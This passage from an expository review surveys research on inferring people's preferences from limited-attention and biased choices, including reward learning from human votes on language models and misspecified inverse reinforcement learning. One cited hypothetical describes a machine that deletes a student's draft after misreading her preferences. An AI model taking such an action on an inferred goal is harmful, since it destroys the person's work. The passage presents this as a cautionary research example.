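Kristensen and Zhu study how much an analyst can learn without knowing the pay-offs. They divide each pay-off into a part that the person knows, such as the price, and a part that she has to find out, such as reliability. The analyst must observe some variables that affect the known part, others that affect the uncertain part, and others that affect the cost of information, and must know which are which. Kristensen and Zhu also assume that the known part doesn't change the person's beliefs about the uncertain part. Someone who takes a high price as a sign of quality,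 as the tea buyer may have done, violates this assumption. The method also works only where people choose every option at least occasionally, so the analyst can't apply it to the shopper who never buys.

If the analyst observes everything that distinguishes one person from another, the data identify the uncertain part of the pay-off and the cost of information, apart from the usual choices of scale and zero point. This holds even if people's beliefs are wrong and the analyst does not know them. To recover the value of the known part, the analyst must either know people's prior beliefs or assume that part of the function is already known and that the rest has a simple additive form. In the second case, the choices also identify the beliefs.

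The results are weaker when people differ in ways that the data set does not record, as they usually do. The data still identify the uncertain part of the pay-off, but to recover the cost of information, the analyst must already know part of its form. To recover the known part of the pay-off, the analyst needs people's beliefs to be correct about whatever the data set omits, and must know what they believe about the rest. Beliefs that are close enough to the truth also suffice. Kristensen and Zhu see little hope of recovering the beliefs themselves. A retailer knows little about the thousands of shoppers in its sales records, so an analyst who suspects that they misjudge the failure rate should still ask them what they think it is, as Abito and Salant did.

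### Whether attention follows the stakes

These calculations also depend on measuring information by entropy. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) developed tests that do not assume a particular formula for the cost of information. The analyst must know the pay-offs and record how often people take each action in each true state. These data are consistent with gathering and using information optimally if and only if they satisfy two conditions.

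The first concerns how she uses what she learns. Suppose half of all devices are fragile, and a shopper buys the warranty for 30% of the fragile ones and 60% of the sturdy ones. Two-thirds of her purchases cover sturdy devices, so she would gain by declining whenever she now buys. Ignorance cannot justify her choices, because she could decline in those cases without learning anything more.

The other condition concerns how she divides her attention between problems. Suppose the right decision is worth $10 more than the wrong one for cheap devices and $50 more for expensive ones. If she is right 80% of the time about cheap devices and 60% of the time about expensive ones, she gains an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = $38 from good decisions about one device of each kind. If she swapped the attention she gives to each, she would gain 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = $46 for the same total effort, so she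 is dividing her attention badly however much effort it takes her.

If she is instead right 60% of the time about cheap devices and 80% about expensive ones, she passes, and the analyst can put limits on her costs. She didn't make the effort to be more accurate about a cheap device, where the extra accuracy would have been worth $2, but she did for an expensive one, where it was worth $10, so the effort costs her between $2 and $10. Observing her choices at other stakes would narrow the range, but a finite set of choices generally leaves the cost only partially identified.

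Caplin and Dean collected data of this kind in experiments and found that, in simple cases, people adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory predicts. This supports treating attention as a response to stakes, at least when the experimenter sets the pay-offs and states them clearly. The findings don't establish what people want, because the tests take the pay-offs as given.

### Close calls and hidden differences

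Developers of language models often train them on human judgements of which of two answers is better. They usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which is noisy rationality for pairs: each answer gets a score, and the log odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference between their scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines what happens if the people judging have limited attention. For a pair of answers,

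log odds = η + β × Δ

where Δ is how much better one answer is on full reflection, β is the attention that people give to the difference, and η is a default tendency to favour one side, perhaps for its position or format. The modified logit formula takes this form if we write it as log odds, with 1/λ as the attention and the weights as the default. Xing uses the theory as motivation and does not derive the equation from it in general.

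Suppose 52.5% of people prefer one answer, so the log odds are 0.1. With no default, the gap in value could be 0.1 with attention 1, or 2 with attention 0.05. In the first case the answers are nearly equal, and in the second most people have missed something important, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in value.

Extra votes don't distinguish low attention from a small gap, because the votes depend only on the product of the two. Even if the analyst knows how much attention people give, low attention makes votes much less informative. By Xing's bound, deciding which answer is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 votes when the log odds are 0.1. If attention halves, the minimum rises to about 1,300, and if attention is zero, no number of votes is enough.

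Differences in attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. People might compare B with C by checking a single figure, but have to read a long argument to compare A with either. Here ε is a small positive number, and the last column sets it to 0.4:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better answer |
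|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. To fit the scores, set C's to zero and call the others a and b. When ε is small and the pairs are equally common, the best fit minimises

(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

which requires 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε. The solution is a = 8/3 ε and b = 10/3 ε, so the model ranks B above A. B's easy victories over C count for more than A's narrow victories over both. Xing finds the same order when solving the equations exactly at ε = 0.4, and collecting more votes on the same pairs would only confirm it.

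An analyst who looked only at the majorities would rank these answers correctly. When there are no defaults and people give every pair some attention, an analyst can infer the order of the answers from the majorities, but not the distances between them. If defaults are unrestricted, the analyst can't infer even the order. Xing shows that any values and attention levels fit the votes perfectly if η is set to the observed log odds minus β × Δ.

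### Votes that no single score can explain

In the example, the log odds of the votes don't add up across pairs of answers, and analysts can check for this in real data. If every answer had one score, the log odds of A over C would equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. That sum is 6ε, which would give A 92% of the votes against C when ε is 0.4, but A gets only 60%. Xing calls the part of the log odds that doesn't add up in this way cyclic.

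Xing measured the cyclic share of the variation in log odds using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Since chance alone produces some cycles, Xing also simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulated sets, and only 0.8% of them had a share at least as high as that of the real votes.

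The excess also appeared with minimums of 50 and 200 votes per pair. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the excess weakened to borderline significance, and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing acknowledges that limited attention may not be the cause. The votes combine many people and many questions, and mixing groups with different tastes can produce cycles even if everyone pays full attention. The website also chose which pairs to show.

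The misfit is also small. The best set of scores loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin toss, so a single score per model predicts these votes almost as well as possible. This is somewhat reassuring for predicting votes but less so for inferring values, because some distortions produce no cycles. For example, if people give every confident-sounding answer the same bonus, the log odds still add up perfectly and the fitted scores include the bonus.

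### Response times and gaze

Votes alone can't separate attention from value, so researchers have looked for evidence in how people decide. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* (2021) when response times can be used to recover a preference from noisy choices.

A woman who takes x 60% of the time doesn't necessarily value x more on average. Perhaps x seems slightly better to her on 60 days out of 100, by 1 unit, and y seems much better on the other 40, by 3 units. Her average then favours y by 0.6 units. Analysts usually rule this out by assuming that the noise has a symmetric distribution. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer assume instead that people decide faster when the difference feels larger. Their condition is that at every point on the clock, she has made at least as many choices of x as of y. The reasoning runs as follows:

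1. Choices of x made within, say, two seconds are the occasions when x seemed better by more than some amount.
2. Choices of y made within two seconds are the occasions when y seemed better by more than the same amount.
3. If x leads at every time limit, large differences in its favour are at least as common as equally large ones in favour of y, whatever size we pick. The average difference therefore favours x.

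In the example, she might take one second to choose y and three to choose x. She then chooses y within two seconds on 40 days and never chooses x that quickly, so the condition fails and the analyst rightly draws no conclusion from the 60%.

Xing looked at response times from an experiment by Gabriela Tavares and colleagues, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the bars was known and ranged from zero to three steps. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while a single choice carried almost none (0.0001 bits). Identifying which of the four possible sizes is correct can take up to two bits, so one response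 time is a weak clue and an analyst would need to average many.

The study also supports the idea that attention varies. Each extra step in the gap raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for one participant and by 2.70 for another, although differences in eyesight or effort could also explain this. For a given gap, looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as for an extra step in the gap. Xing treats this as an example of a default, but cautions that people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

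Xing suggests that annotation platforms release response times to help distinguish near-ties from large differences that people failed to resolve. The experiment provides only limited support for this, because participants judged angles with a correct answer on display, and all the large gaps were visible. Someone comparing two long answers might skim, miss a serious error and respond quickly, or search for it without finding it and respond slowly. The method in *Time Will Tell* has the same limit, because it recovers the difference a person felt, and a flaw she never noticed doesn't affect that.

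A better way to tell the cases apart is to change how closely people examine the answers. If 52% prefer an answer, and 80% prefer it after being shown a calculation error in the other one, the original vote was close because many voters had missed the error. If the vote stays at 52% after people able to find such errors have checked both answers thoroughly, the answers are probably about equally good.

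## Fitting models of biased and limited planning

People can notice everything that matters and still plan badly, because they give in to temptations they didn't foresee or stop thinking a few steps too early. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer who allows for every possible planner learns nothing about the reward. Researchers who study flawed plans therefore list a limited number of ways people might plan, and look for the combination of goal, beliefs and planner that best explains the behaviour.

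Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this approach, Bayesian inverse planning, as a model of how people understand one another's actions. It works as follows:

1. List the hypotheses. Each one specifies what the person wants, what she believes and how she plans. Give each a prior probability.
2. Simulate a person who fits each hypothesis, and work out how likely she would be to act as the real person did.
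3. Multiply each prior by this likelihood, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat the simulation and the update with each new action.

In most inverse reinforcement learning, the hypotheses differ only in the reward, and all share one planner, noisy rationality.

### The walk past the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, also modeled false beliefs and inconsistency over time. In their main example, a hungry woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café. The route passes a doughnut shop, and she stops there to eat instead. Another branch of the same doughnut chain was closer to where she started.

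Someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the near branch, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. If we assume she is noisily rational, at least one of her decisions must therefore have been a mistake.

Evans and colleagues offer another explanation, *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth its full value and the $110, still a day away, is worth only $55, so she takes the $100. The exponential discounting in the boiler example never produces this reversal, because each extra period reduces a reward by the same proportion.

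Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 to the woman, the café meal is worth 10, and k is 1 per minute. The near branch is 4 minutes from her starting point, the far branch 5 and the café 7.

| Option | Value when she sets out | Value at the door of the far branch |
|---|---|---|
| Near branch | 5/5 = 1.00 | – |
| Far branch | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5 |
| Café | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

She sets out for the café because it has the highest value, but at the door of the far branch the doughnut is worth more. A *naive* planner doesn't predict this, because when she imagines arriving at the door, she still discounts both meals from the moment she set out. A *sophisticated* planner resets the delay to zero, as she will when she gets there, and so predicts that the short route will end in a doughnut worth only 0.83 to her now. If an 8-minute route to the café avoids the shops, she will take it, because its value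 of 10/9 = 1.11 is higher than the near branch's. Otherwise, she will go straight to the near branch.

If she takes the naive walk and k is 1, the café meal must be worth between 1.6 and 3 times as much to her as a doughnut. Below 1.6 she would have gone to the near branch, and above 3 she would have walked on. If k is 0.5, the range narrows to 1.5 to 2, and if k is 0.125 or less, no values of the meal and the doughnut produce the walk without a slip. The observer therefore has to infer her tastes and her impatience together.

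Consistent behaviour reveals less about impatience than inconsistent behaviour does. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) has a machine infer a simulated person's hyperbolic discount rate while working with them. Simulated people with a rate of 2 or more took the inconsistent route, but those with a rate of 0.5 or less behaved like exponential discounters. A machine that saw someone take the consistent route would therefore be unable to tell which of the low rates that person had.

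### Temptation or ignorance?

The woman may not have known about the near branch. To compare the explanations, suppose the observer gives four hypotheses equal prior probability and sets the noise, σ, at 0.25. For simplicity, each simulated woman plans as if she will make no slips later. The two simulated women who prefer doughnuts value them at 5 and the café at 2.

| Hypothesis | Passes the near branch | Then stops at the far branch | Updated probability |
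|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the café; naive, with k at 1 | 73% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| Prefers the café; doesn't discount | Almost 100% | Almost never | Almost 0% |
| Prefers doughnuts; knows both branches; k at 1 | 34% | Almost 100% | 16% |
| Prefers doughnuts; doesn't know the near branch; k at 1 | 100% | Almost 100% | 48% |

Ignorance is the more probable explanation. The difference would probably be larger if the observer didn't know her tastes, because temptation produces this walk only when the two meals are close enough in value, whereas ignorance produces it for anyone who likes doughnuts best. A sign advertising the near branch would help the observer tell which explanation is right. She would go to that branch next time if she hadn't known about it, but would set off for the café again if she had been tempted.

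Evans and colleagues wrote each simulated person as a short computer program with unknown tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise. They calculated probabilities over a grid of possible values for these unknowns. They also let each meal have a delayed effect, so that a doughnut could be tempting but bad for the person overall. They compared the results with human judgements of the same walks.

In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and had shown a preference for the café on two earlier trips. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of the doughnut stop, and avoiding it as the most plausible explanation of the long detour. In a second experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned ignorance and plain preference more often than temptation. For example, some who saw the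 detour thought the walker was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs.

In the last experiment, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long detour to the café on one. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise. Of 50 people, 54% said the walker preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so the result doesn't exclude an even split, and a share of people is a different kind of quantity from a probability. The result is still evidence against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often.

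These experiments test whether the model's inferences from behaviour match people's, but people could all make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for a standard other than human judgement.

An analyst who saw only the restaurants' sales would learn much less. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) proves that overall choice shares can't reveal how common each type of chooser is unless the analyst can pair every type with a different option that it might choose. Tempted walkers and walkers who don't know the near branch all end up at the far branch, so its sales can't separate them, however many customers it has. The paper also shows that observing choices on several occasions, such as before and after the sign went up, can help, provided that the types behave differently enough across those occasions.

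### What a person can see

A walker's beliefs also change as she sees more of the town. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, model how people use someone's actions to jointly infer that person's beliefs, desires and percepts (what the person could see at each point).

For example, suppose a man standing beside a sandwich stall walks to the corner, sees that the street beyond it is empty, and comes back for a sandwich. An observer who keeps track of what the man can see will conclude that he was hoping for something better and changed his plan when he saw that it wasn't there. If the observer instead assumed that the man already knew what was round the corner, the observer would have to treat the walk as a mistake.

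We can't tell from the trip alone how much he wanted the other food, because we don't know how likely he thought he was to find it. Suppose a sandwich is worth 6 to him, noodles are worth 10, and walking each way subtracts 2. If p is his probability that a noodle stall is round the corner, looking is worth 8p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds 6 only if p is above two-thirds. If noodles are worth 20, he will look whenever p is above a quarter. The same ambiguity between belief and value arose with the warranty. Watching him on a day when he can see every stall from the start would reveal which food he prefers, because his guesses would no longer matter.

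### Planning only part of the way

People also run out of patience while planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan up to some budget, follows the most promising partial plan she has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The budget is the number of situations she can examine, and it varies at random, with medium budgets the most common and very large ones rare.

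Their main test is a maze with doors, keys and three coloured gems, where each key opens one door. In one run, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, then can't get through the next door. It should have collected two other keys first. Under a noisy rationality model, such a mistake is less likely the more the agent loses by it, but an agent that stops planning before the second door will waste the key however much it values the gem. A mistake that puts the gem out of reach can therefore be good evidence that the agent wanted it.

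The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps simulated planners for each possible goal, ten per goal in the main tests. After each observed move, it extends a simulated plan only if that plan has run out or no longer fits the situation, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal. It then gives more weight to the planners whose moves match the observed ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning under noisy rationality. That method had to estimate the value of about 100,000 situations in the gem maze. It failed to converge and did no better than guessing. They therefore added an "oracle" version, which was given the paths in advance and could concentrate on the situations that mattered. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method ranked the true goal first.

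| Task | Possible goals | Partial planner, a quarter of the way | Oracle, a quarter of the way | Partial planner, three-quarters of the way | Oracle, three-quarters of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53 | 42 | 67 | 86 |
| Gem maze | 3 | 74 | 44 | 74 | 80 |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 78 | 73 | 91 | 96 |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 65 | 94 | 87 | 100 |

The partial planner was ahead early in three of the four tasks, but it was behind late in all four. It had a large advantage over the ordinary version mostly because it needed less computation, not because it modelled human error better. The test also favoured it because the same kind of planner had generated the flawed paths.

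The comparison with human judgement is better evidence for the model's psychological assumptions. Eight people judged the likely goal at several points along ten paths in the gem maze. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the partial planner's and at 0.51 with the oracle's, though eight judges is a small pilot. The methods differed most clearly when the agent turned back for a key it had missed. The oracle still gave a high probability to the gem that the agent was leaving behind, because under noisy rationality an agent is fairly likely to undo a step. When five volunteers did the tasks themselves, the partial planner ranked the right goal first at the three-quarter point in 79% of gem mazes and 73% of spelling tasks.

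In all these tests, the true goal was on a list of at most 20 possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can pursue endlessly many goals, and that many of these are only steps towards something else.

### Inferring how long someone thinks

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates how much planning each person or group does. In its opening example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. Noisy rationality can't explain the switch, because its probabilities depend only on each star's value and the length of the route to it.

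In Jacob and colleagues' model, an agent draws a budget at each step from a distribution specific to the person or group being modeled, runs a planning procedure until the budget is used up, and picks an action. Since the observer never sees the budget, the likelihood of an action is an average over all possible budgets. A separate run for every budget would be slow, so the researchers use *anytime* algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they stop. One long run then supplies the answers for all the shorter ones.

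They tested the model on three tasks:

- In a maze with five exits, five simulated agents looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. The comparison model was noisy rationality.
- In a colour game, one person described a colour so that a partner could pick it out from three. A thoughtful speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. The budget counts rounds of reasoning about the listener, and the comparison model varied the speaker's noise instead.
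- In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The comparison model varied how far the search relied on a player's habitual moves.

| Task | How the model grouped people | Accuracy of the comparison model | Accuracy of the budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | By agent | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game | By skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour game | By difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
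| Chess | By player's rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The only large gain came in the maze, where the agents planned exactly as the model assumes. With human data, the gains were about half a point at most, and in one case the budget model did worse.

The estimated budgets are more impressive, because they appear to reflect how much people think. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, and stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener.

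This doesn't show that the model recovers what the agents want. The chess test assumed that the goal was winning, so it provides little evidence about whether the model can infer unknown rewards. In the maze, the model recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors came from the rewards it inferred.

### Choices that change with the menu

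Another challenge to noisy rationality comes from people who choose differently between two options when a third appears. In the noisy-rationality formula, a new option reduces every other option's share by the same proportion, so it can't make any of them more popular. Douglas Wedell found otherwise in 1991. He offered people gambles such as these:

- A: an 83% chance of $12
- B: a 67% chance of $15
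- Decoy: a 62% chance of $13

A and B are both worth about $10 on average. The decoy has a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than B, but a bigger prize than A. Adding it made people more likely to choose B. Adding a different decoy, a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than A in both respects, made them more likely to choose A. About 20% of choices showed this reversal.

Many psychologists took such reversals as proof that people don't maximise value. Howes, Warren and colleagues argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016) that a value-maximiser with limited powers of calculation should show these reversals. In their model, a person makes a noisy estimate of each gamble's value and also compares the gambles on each feature, noting which has the better chance of winning and which has the bigger prize. The person then picks the gamble with the highest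 expected value given both kinds of evidence.

A calculation shows why the comparisons help. Suppose she knows only how the gambles rank and that chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and prizes between $0 and $20.

1. With two gambles, the better chance averages two-thirds and the worse one-third, and prizes divide in the same way. A has the better chance and the smaller prize, so it is worth ⅔ × $6.67 = $4.44. B is worth ⅓ × $13.33, which is also $4.44.
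2. With the decoy, the three chances average 75%, 50% and 25%, and the three prizes average $15, $10 and $5.
3. A has the best chance and the smallest prize, so it is worth 0.75 × $5 = $3.75. B has the middle chance and the biggest prize, so it is worth 0.5 × $15 = $7.50.

*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* explains that the decoy is informative because the person treats all the gambles as samples from the same environment. If she could calculate perfectly, comparing the gambles would give her no further information, and the model predicts no reversals.

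Howes and colleagues adjusted three parameters to fit Wedell's results and matched them with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. Like people, the model showed no reversal in a control condition where the decoy favoured neither gamble. When they fitted it only to switches in the opposite direction, it still predicted the effect but overestimated its size.

On this account, a person's preferences stay the same. *Learning What to Want* argues instead that value depends on the context, and proposes a test. If a decoy teaches people something lasting about stable values, they should keep their new choice when the decoy disappears, and the effect shouldn't recur. Existing evidence shows that experimenters can produce the effect repeatedly. But someone who estimates the values afresh at every choice, as in the model of Howes and colleagues, could also switch back and forth, so repetition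 alone doesn't settle which account is right.

Building the tables for the 2016 model took between one and fifty billion simulated samples, which made the model impractical for inferring preferences. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one neural network to approximate the person's value estimates and another to predict the resulting choices. They compared this human-like model with the Bradley–Terry model and with the linear context logit, in which the average features of a menu change each feature's weight. They also tested a combination of the human-like model and the logit.

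In one of De Peuter and colleagues' data sets, people had judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and small groups had separately ranked larger sets of districts. The researchers could therefore check whether the values they inferred from the paired judgments agreed with the rankings. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Error in predicting choices | Agreement with rankings |
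|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Linear context logit | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Human-like model | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Combination | 3,276 | 0.53 |

The linear context logit predicted choices better than the human-like model, but the values it inferred matched the rankings much less closely. This supports Christiano's argument that predictive accuracy is the wrong standard for choosing a model of error. The evidence comes from only six sets of rankings, and the human-like model also used prior assumptions about how people choose. On a data set about cars, the linear context logit predicted best.

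### Learning the planner from data

A biased person's choices can reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's, but only if the observer knows the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with a larger reward in one direction and a smaller one in another. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can tell which reward is larger.

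Assuming the wrong bias can lead to absurd inferences about preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

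Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Researchers who know a person's rewards can train the network to imitate that person's planning. They can also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its policy matches the person's.

Training both at once runs into the impossibility result, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

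- *Some rewards are known.* The network learns the person's planner from tasks with known rewards, and the researchers then use it to infer the rewards in the other tasks.
- *The person is close to optimal.* The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner. The researchers then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids. Some were optimal, some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each of these came with and without noise. The score is the reward an optimal planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

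| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume optimality | 67.0% |
| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both standard assumptions on average, but the neural network planned imperfectly. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, against 87% for the method with known rewards and 88.5% for the method that started from an optimal planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that the accuracy lost by using a network outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more favorable to learning, because the exact algorithm scored only 9% when the person was merely noisy and averaged 72% across all 12 kinds of simulated person. The size of the loss also reflects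 the networks available in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected better networks to reduce it.

The last row of the table shows a more fundamental problem. Without a starting assumption, the method was the best at predicting behaviour but recovered almost none of the reward, as the theorem allows. On new grids, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

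Both successful methods depend on information that the behaviour doesn't contain. One requires some rewards to be known, so someone must have established what the person wanted in those tasks. The other assumes that the person is close to optimal, so someone must have decided that she is usually good at getting what she wants. The assumption that she plans in a similar way across similar tasks is also strong, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people may have different habits for different problems. For example, a student who misjudges how long a paper will take may estimate the time it takes to walk to the library quite accurately.

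## What a wrong model of the chooser does to the inferred values

A woman takes $10 now instead of $15 in two weeks. Each week of delay halves the value of money to her, so the $15 is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 × 15 = $3.75 to her. An observer who assumes a weekly discount factor of 0.9 puts it at 0.9 × 0.9 × 15 = $12.15. To explain her choice, he has to conclude that the immediate $10 is worth more than $12.15 to her.

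With cash he would probably notice the mistake, since $10 in hand can hardly be worth over $12. But if she had chosen a lunch worth $10 to her, an inferred value above $12.15 would look like a fact about her tastes, and a helper who relied on it might spend $12 of her money on the lunch.

Collecting more choices of this kind makes the observer's estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. If he varies the delayed sum, he will find that she switches from the lunch to the money at $40, which is worth $10 to her today. He converts the $40 at his own rate and concludes that the lunch is worth $32.40 to her, more than three times its actual value.

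Some misspecification is unavoidable. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that human behaviour differs detectably from data simulated with the standard models. An analyst therefore needs to know how wrong the inferred values can be when the model is only slightly wrong.

### Why good predictions don't confirm the values

The observer in the lunch example always correctly predicts whether the woman will prefer the lunch to a given sum of money in two weeks, because he overestimates the value of both by the same factor, 3.24, and the errors cancel.

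In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, like Christiano, warned against judging a model by its predictions. Machine learning researchers usually test a model on held-out data, and a wrong model can pass that test while getting the preferences wrong.

A different kind of choice can expose the error. Offered the lunch or $25 next week, the woman takes the money, which is worth $12.50 to her today. The observer thinks the money is worth $22.50 to her and the lunch $32.40, so he predicts that she will choose the lunch. The test choices therefore need to vary whatever the model may get wrong, which here is the delay.

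Steinhardt and Evans also worried about long-term plans, in which people put up with unpleasant work to reach a distant goal. Suppose a man's discount factor is 0.90 per period and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer then underestimates the discounted value of a goal two periods away by about 2%, but of a goal 50 periods away by 43%, and may conclude that the man enjoys the work for its own sake.

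### Errors that leave the reward usable

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the model of the chooser do no harm. They assume an observer with unlimited data on a person's behaviour who uses the wrong model to infer a reward from it. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

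Values inferred with the wrong noise level pass even the stricter test. The noisy-rationality formula depends only on the ratio of the values to σ, so an observer who assumes σ is $100 when it is really $50 can fit the same choices by doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

This protection doesn't cover the amounts once the observer adds outside facts in dollars. Suppose he knows that the boiler owner pays $70 for a service. With σ at $100, he takes her 90% servicing rate to mean that a service leaves her $220 better off, twice the true figure. He then calculates that a worn boiler costs her $322 a year, but the true cost is $200.

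The observer can also be wrong about the pattern of a person's slips. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer will still find the best policies if, in every state, the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. For example, suppose a man likes soup best, then salad, then cake, but has a weakness for cake, so he orders soup 50% of the time, cake 35% and salad 15%. The observer correctly infers that the man likes soup best but ranks cake above salad, so a helper would bring him cake instead of salad whenever the soup ran out. If the man gave in to cake most of the time, the observer would get even his favorite dish wrong.

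This result applies to a version of noisy rationality in which people plan as if they will make no slips later. It doesn't apply to people who allow for their own future slips, as the boiler owners do, because they may often take actions that would be second-best for a perfect planner. A model that assumes perfect choice does worst. Skalse and Abate find that it tolerates no error, since the observer has to treat every slip as the person's best option.

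### When a small error is enough

None of these models can guarantee the right answer if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong. Skalse and Abate's later work shows that even a nearly correct discount factor may not lead to a reward with similar best policies, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the person's, the observer can't be sure of inferring a reward closer than 0.5 to the true one. The proof requires only that actions affect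 what happens next and that the reward could be anything.

For example, a woman can borrow $9,000 today and repay $10,000 in a year. Her yearly discount factor is 0.89, so the repayment costs her $8,900 in today's money and the loan leaves her $100 better off. She dislikes dealing with the bank as much as she would dislike losing $60. Overall she gains $40, so she usually borrows.

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 thinks that the repayment costs her $9,000 and that the loan itself therefore gains her nothing. He sees her behave as if borrowing were worth $40, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor leads him to conclude that she enjoys dealing with the bank when she actually dislikes it. With a loan ten times as large, the error in his estimate would be $1,000. The proof uses reward shaping to build sums of any size that cancel exactly at one discount factor and leave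 a remainder at any other.

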